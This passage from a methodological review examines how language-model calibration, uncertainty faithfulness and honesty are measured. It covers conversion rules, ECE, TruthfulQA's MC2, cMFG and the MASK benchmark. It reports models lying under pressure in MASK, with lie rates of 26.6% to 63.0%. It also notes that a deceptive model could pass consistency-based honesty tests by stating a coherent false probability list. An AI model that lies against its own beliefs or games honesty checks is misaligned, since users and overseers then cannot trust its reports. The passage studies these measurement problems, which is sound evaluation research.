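| X, proportional | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| X, Shin | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| X, odds-ratio | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| X, additive | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| X, power | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Y, any of these | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Y has a lower ECE on the top answer than X under the proportional and power rules, but a higher one under the other three. Y has a lower Brier score under all five, because X would score 0.24 even with perfect calibration. So a ranking by ECE depends more on the conversion rule here than a ranking by a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

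With letter probabilities, the usual choice is whether to divide them by their total. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated ECE both ways for 125 combinations of small model, dataset and prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B classifying the sentiment of film reviews, ECE was 0.891 without division and 0.066 with it.

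Off-option mass can explain differences this large. In the earlier example, a letter had 0.03 out of a total of 0.04. If that answer were right 75% of the time, the undivided score would be 72 percentage points too low, while the divided score would be exactly right. The average difference was largest, at 0.247, for prompts with three worked examples. This is surprising because Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a single worked example brought the total near 1. Researchers therefore need to check the total for their own prompts.

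Müller and colleagues found that the total of the scores depended more on whether the model had understood the task format than on its general uncertainty. They had expected a low total to reflect that uncertainty, which is one argument for leaving the scores undivided. They concluded that undivided probabilities give a misleading picture of calibration.

The text before the answer also affects measured calibration. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports an experiment with five open-weight models and four question sets that kept the answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt used for reading the answer's average token probability. This probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The change reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and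 dataset.

The average AUROC of the token probabilities also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. Rescaling can't reproduce this increase, because the order of the answers changed. The effect was much smaller when the models chose among lettered options.

### What a fitted conversion can hide

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports that temperature scaling gave a low ECE to models whose stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, because it assigned nearly the same confidence to every answer. Ranking models by ECE after temperature scaling could therefore put such a model first.

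More flexible conversions can also change the order of the scores. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), a conversion based on bins gave the lowest ECE but lowered AUROC, probably because it assigns the same value to different scores in a bin.

Calibration also depends on the share of true statements in the data. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) converts a measure of how strongly a model's likelihoods support a statement into a probability, using an assumed value for that share. With an assumed share of one half, ECE was 0.1 when half the statements were true and 0.4 for the most unbalanced mixture. Correcting the assumed share lowered ECE to as little as 0.04 and didn't change AUROC.

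The same problem can arise with multiple-choice questions. A conversion fitted to a model's top answers that are right 80% of the time may be poorly calibrated on a test that scores all four options, of which only 25% are right.

When a conversion produces few distinct values, even a metric based on the order of the scores can depend on how its curve is drawn. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence measures by the area under a curve showing how accuracy rises as a user discards the least confident answers. One measure, agreement among four sampled replies, can take only a few values. It ranked first, with an area of 0.808, when straight lines joined the available thresholds, but last, with 0.683, when the curve used steps, which represent the thresholds a user can actually choose.

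### How current benchmarks collect confidence

Benchmark procedures include several of these choices, often described in a sentence or an appendix. Michael and colleagues use the proportional rule, which divides each probability by the total. Suppose a model's stated probabilities are 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 1.10. The proportional rule gives the top answer 0.82, and the power rule gives it 0.88. If many lists were like this, the six-point difference would be large compared with the nine-point average overconfidence that Michael and colleagues report.

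They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and lists that gave every option zero, since these lists can't be divided by their total. To compare models on the same questions, they kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced one set of logic questions from 230 to 86. The remaining questions may be easier than the discarded ones, which would affect measured overconfidence.

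Their ECE uses ten equal bins plus a separate one for a confidence of exactly 1. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 1.00 and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.92 and are right 99% of the time. If both halves share a bin, their errors partly cancel and the ECE is 0.015. With a separate bin for 1.00, it is 0.085.

Other researchers ask only about the chosen answer, so there is no total to correct. Karmakar and Chatterjee's prompt tells the model to "state your confidence in your answer above as a decimal probability". On MMLU-Pro, a hard set of ten-option questions, this stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy on average. It also ranked the models differently from their letter probabilities:

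| Model | ECE, letter probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.497 | 0.783 |

Asking "How confident are you in your answer?" with a percentage scale led to the same conclusion about overconfidence but changed the size of the gap. Some prompts also produced few usable numbers. With one wording, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies about film reviews. An average over so few replies would be almost useless for judging that model.

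A third approach has models choose among verbal classes with numerical ranges. Kumaran and colleagues used ten, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). To calculate ECE, a researcher has to pick a number within each range. If answers in the top class are right 98% of the time, the midpoint of 0.95 makes the model look underconfident by three percentage points, while 1.00 makes it look overconfident by two.

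Errors in marking the answers also affect measured calibration. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for reasoning before the answer but read only the first character of the reply, measured accuracy on a set of science questions fell from about 80% to 14%. Forcing the model to finish with a letter after the same reasoning restored it to 81%. Even a well-calibrated model would have a very large ECE if it were calculated from the wrong marks.

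Some tests avoid converting scores into probabilities by scoring what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes a measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting it doesn't know. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model came first on the overall index, which also rewards factual recall, but 15th on that measure. The overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight the index gives to recall and to wrong answers.

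### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, contains questions that many people answer with a common misconception. It has two multiple-choice scores based on the probability of each answer's text, and the model doesn't see the list of answers. The first, MC1, is the share of questions on which the one true answer has a higher probability than every false one. The second, MC2, allows several true answers. If $T$ is the set of true answers and $F$ the set of false ones, a question's score is

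$$\mathrm{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{y \in T} P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y \in T} P(y \mid x) + \sum_{y \in F} P(y \mid x)}$$

This method applies the proportional rule, then adds up the shares of the true answers. The result is the probability that the model writes a true answer, given that it writes one of those listed. It measures the model's credence only if the model's probability of writing each answer matches its credence in that answer.

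Suppose two true answers have probabilities of 0.010 and 0.002, and two false ones have 0.030 and 0.006. MC2 is 0.012 divided by 0.048, or 0.25. A temperature of 2 raises it to 0.37, and higher temperatures bring it closer to 0.50, the share of listed answers that are true. Flattening therefore makes a model that prefers misconceptions look more truthful. The power rule also raises the score, to 0.42, because it flattens probabilities when the total is below 1.

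MC2 also depends on which answers are listed. Adding another wording of a true answer, with a probability of 0.010, would raise MC2 from 0.25 to 0.38. Temperature and the bookmakers' rules don't affect MC1 because they keep the answers in the same order, but corrections for length or wording can change it.

Separate yes/no questions might give a different result. The same model could give the two true answers 0.90 and 0.80 when asked whether each is true, and the false ones 0.30 and 0.20. It would then rate the misconceptions as probably false even though it tends to write them. Researchers shouldn't normalize these four scores to sum to 1, because more than one answer can be true. They could instead calculate the Brier score of each judgement, which averages 0.045 here.

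None of these versions tests honesty directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that truthfulness benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct. A model that sincerely believes a misconception scores low on TruthfulQA, while one that knows the truth scores high even if it would lie in other situations.

### Whether a model's words match its confidence

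A more direct test compares how sure a model sounds with how sure it is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call the first quantity decisiveness and have another language model estimate it from the wording. "It was 1961" is decisive, while "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" is less so. For the second quantity, they sample 20 more answers and calculate the share that don't contradict the original one. If a response makes $n$ claims with decisiveness $d_i$ and confidence $c_i$, its faithfulness is

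$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|$$

A faithfulness test compares a model's words with its own behaviour instead of with an answer key, so a model can be wrong and still be faithful. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) makes the same distinction between faithfulness and ordinary calibration.

But the test assumes that the share of agreeing samples equals the model's credence, and that share depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model's next-token probabilities are 0.60 for one answer and 0.40 for another, and it sounds 70% sure of the first. At a temperature of 1, about 60% of samples give the first answer, so the model overclaims by 10 points. At 0.5, the share rises to about 69%, which nearly matches how sure the model sounds. At a temperature close to zero, every sample gives the first answer, so the model underclaims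 by 30 points.

Averaging faithfulness over questions would favour models that are usually confident, since a model that always sounds certain would get a score equal to its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore give ten levels of confidence equal weight in the average, which they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). The five models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. Gemini Ultra achieved the best result, 0.70, when instructed to hedge if uncertain.

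They use 0.5 as the baseline because a model that always sounds certain gets that score. However, a constant decisiveness of $d$ gives

$$1 - \int_0^1 |d-v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

This is 0.5 when $d$ is 1 but 0.75 when $d$ is 0.5. A model that sounded 50% sure whatever its confidence would therefore beat every model in the study. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence and found only a weak correlation, which is better evidence that the models' hedging was uninformative.

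*MetaFaith* (2025) uses the same faithfulness formula, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models still typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on cMFG. Because constant hedging can score 0.75, small improvements within this range don't establish that a model has become better at expressing its uncertainty.

Reasoning models make the comparison harder because their confidence can change as they work. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's internal confidence at each reasoning step in three ways. The first combines token probabilities with the model's hidden states, the second uses only token probabilities, and the third samples ten continuations and counts how many agree with the original step. The table shows average faithfulness for two models,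 using a version of cMFG limited to the range of confidence each model displays.

| Estimate of internal confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and token probabilities | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.660 | 0.674 |

The smaller DeepSeek model is more faithful by the first two estimates, and QwQ by the third. The estimate from token probabilities also involves an arbitrary conversion. Its raw value has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw value of 6 becomes 0.75, so a model that sounded 70% sure would understate its confidence by five points. Dividing by 10 would give 0.60, so the same model would overstate its confidence by ten points.

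Across whole reasoning traces, the rank correlation with decisiveness was 0.631 for the token-probability estimate and 0.104 for agreement among samples. Rank correlations don't depend on scale, so the two estimates must order the traces differently, which a better scale wouldn't fix.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports the correlation between stated and internal confidence separately from the size of the gap between them for 30 models. Models trained to follow instructions sometimes had a higher correlation but also larger gaps. It is better to report the two measures separately because a single score would have hidden one of these results.

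A gap between a model's stated confidence and its letter probabilities may also mean that the two measure different things. Kumaran found that stated confidence reflects a model's willingness to stand by an answer, and this also held for reasoning models. A model with such a gap may therefore be reporting that willingness accurately, in which case it would be wrong to call it dishonest.

### MASK and other tests of lying

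MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In each test, the model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. It separately answers neutral questions about the same fact. Another model then extracts the claim from each reply. If the statement made under pressure differs from the belief expressed in the neutral answers, it counts as a lie.

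Ren and colleagues establish a model's belief by asking the neutral question three times, and they add two indirect questions for yes/no facts. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. This replaces degrees of credence with an all-or-nothing judgment based on whether the answers agree.

Agreement among a model's answers is a poor guide to the strength of its belief. A model that always gives the answer it considers more likely would agree with itself every time, even if its credence were only 0.55. If another model gave one answer with a probability of 0.70 on each attempt, three attempts would all agree only 37% of the time. MASK would usually assign a belief to the first model and none to the second, even if the second had the higher credence.

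The form of the question can also determine whether a statement counts as a lie. Suppose the model in the running example states under pressure that B is the answer. It would choose A if asked which of the four options is right, so its statement would count as a lie. But it would give "yes" a probability of 0.60 if asked only whether B is right, which makes the same statement look sincere. Every rule in the opening table lowers B to 0.35 or less, so on this question all the conversions suggest that the statement is a lie, while the raw score suggests that it is sincere.

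MASK's main score is the share of all examples on which a model lies. Among ten prominent models tested in early 2025, it ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Examples where the model has no consistent belief never count as lies, so an inconsistent model can look more honest. For instance, if two models each lie on half of the examples where they have a consistent belief, but one has such a belief on 60% of examples and the other on 90%, their scores are 30% and 45%.

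Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which may partly explain their finding that models trained with more computing power were less honest (rank correlation −0.60). Calculating the rate only among examples with consistent beliefs would remove this effect, as they do in a separate analysis of how much models value honesty.

Two checks support the method in general. Ren and colleagues labeled cases by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. When they later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its reply matched the benchmark's label 83.6% of the time.

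*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in one of MASK's six categories, the prompt supplies the relevant facts and the model is asked no belief questions. This in effect assigns the model a credence of 1 in whatever the prompt states. That is reasonable for a simple fact, but a model might have reason to doubt the prompt.

MASK remains in use. Anthropic lists it alongside tests of factual errors and false premises in the honesty and hallucinations section of an April 2026 system card, a document describing tests of a new model.

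### What each view implies for honesty

If a researcher uses the proportional rule for all honesty tests, any stated confidence above 50% counts as overclaiming when the raw scores total 2.0. The test penalizes a model for giving high scores to rival answers, even if the yes/no prompt inflated them. Adding more wrong answers with nonzero scores makes the same stated confidence look even more overconfident.

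Corrections for length have a similar effect when they flatten the probabilities. In the earlier example of two ten-token answers, the more likely one had a probability of 0.999 from the summed score and 0.67 from the average per token. A model that stated 95% would underclaim by about five points against the summed score and overclaim by 28 against the average. Removing a letter preference is easier to justify, since an honest report shouldn't depend on which letter an answer has.

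The bookmakers' rules give the top answer a higher probability than the proportional rule does, and give unlikely answers lower ones. Confident statements about the top answer are therefore less likely to count as overclaiming, and statements about unlikely answers are more likely to. If the running example's model tells a user that C has a 10% chance, it underclaims by five percentage points under the proportional rule, which gives C 0.15, but overclaims by seven under the power rule, which gives C 0.03. A test that covers only top answers would miss this change from underclaiming to overclaiming.

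Fitting to correct answers can make an honesty test penalize honest answers and reward dishonest ones. In the earlier example, the model's credence is 0.97 but its fitted probability is 0.70. It would appear to overclaim by 27 points if it honestly said it was 97% sure, but would pass if it said 70% while still believing 97%. Fitting is appropriate for testing whether users can rely on the stated number, but such a test measures calibration rather than honesty.

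Joint elicitation creates the opposite risk, because a model can pass an honesty test by making consistent statements. In the running example, if the model lists 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the list exactly matches its stated confidence of 70%, but it hides an incoherence that is visible in the separate scores. A deceptive model could also write a coherent false list as easily as a single false number. Agreement between two statements is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than agreement between a statement and a choice with consequences.

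### What to report

Researchers should publish the raw scores for every option and the totals, so that others can apply a different rule. For letter probabilities, the raw scores are the probabilities before division. Saving the full replies also helps. Karmakar and Chatterjee could correct their accuracy figures only because they had kept the text.

To reproduce a result, readers need to know not only the name of the rule but also what happened to scores of exactly 0 or 1, lists with a total of zero, and replies without a usable number. They also need the share of usable replies for each prompt and dataset, because an average over prompts can hide a complete failure on one of them. For ECE, they need to know the bins and whether the figure covers all options or only the top answer.

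When the conversion has a fitted constant, the researcher should fit it on separate questions, using the same prompt as in the test. The prompt matters because a conversion fitted in one context didn't carry over to another in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. The researcher should also report the fitted value and the share of right answers in the fitting data. AUROC and a proper scoring rule should accompany ECE, so that readers can see whether a low ECE comes from giving every answer nearly the same confidence.

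The most useful addition would be to repeat the main comparison under several rules. In the running example, a model that claimed to be 95% sure of A would overclaim under all five rules, and one that claimed 40% would underclaim under all of them. For a claim of 70%, the verdict depends on the rule. An honesty test could report the share of answers where the model overclaims under every rule, the share where it underclaims under every rule, and the share where the verdict depends on the rule. Model rankings could be reported the same way, and should include margins of error for the differences between models.

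Researchers need to choose the rules before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could add an extreme conversion to make an unwelcome finding look fragile, or leave one out to make a welcome finding look solid. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest limiting this freedom through preregistration, which means publishing the planned analysis in advance. The plan should also cover awkward replies. Michael and colleagues preregistered their study but had no procedure for lists of zeros, so they had to decide how to handle them after collecting the data.
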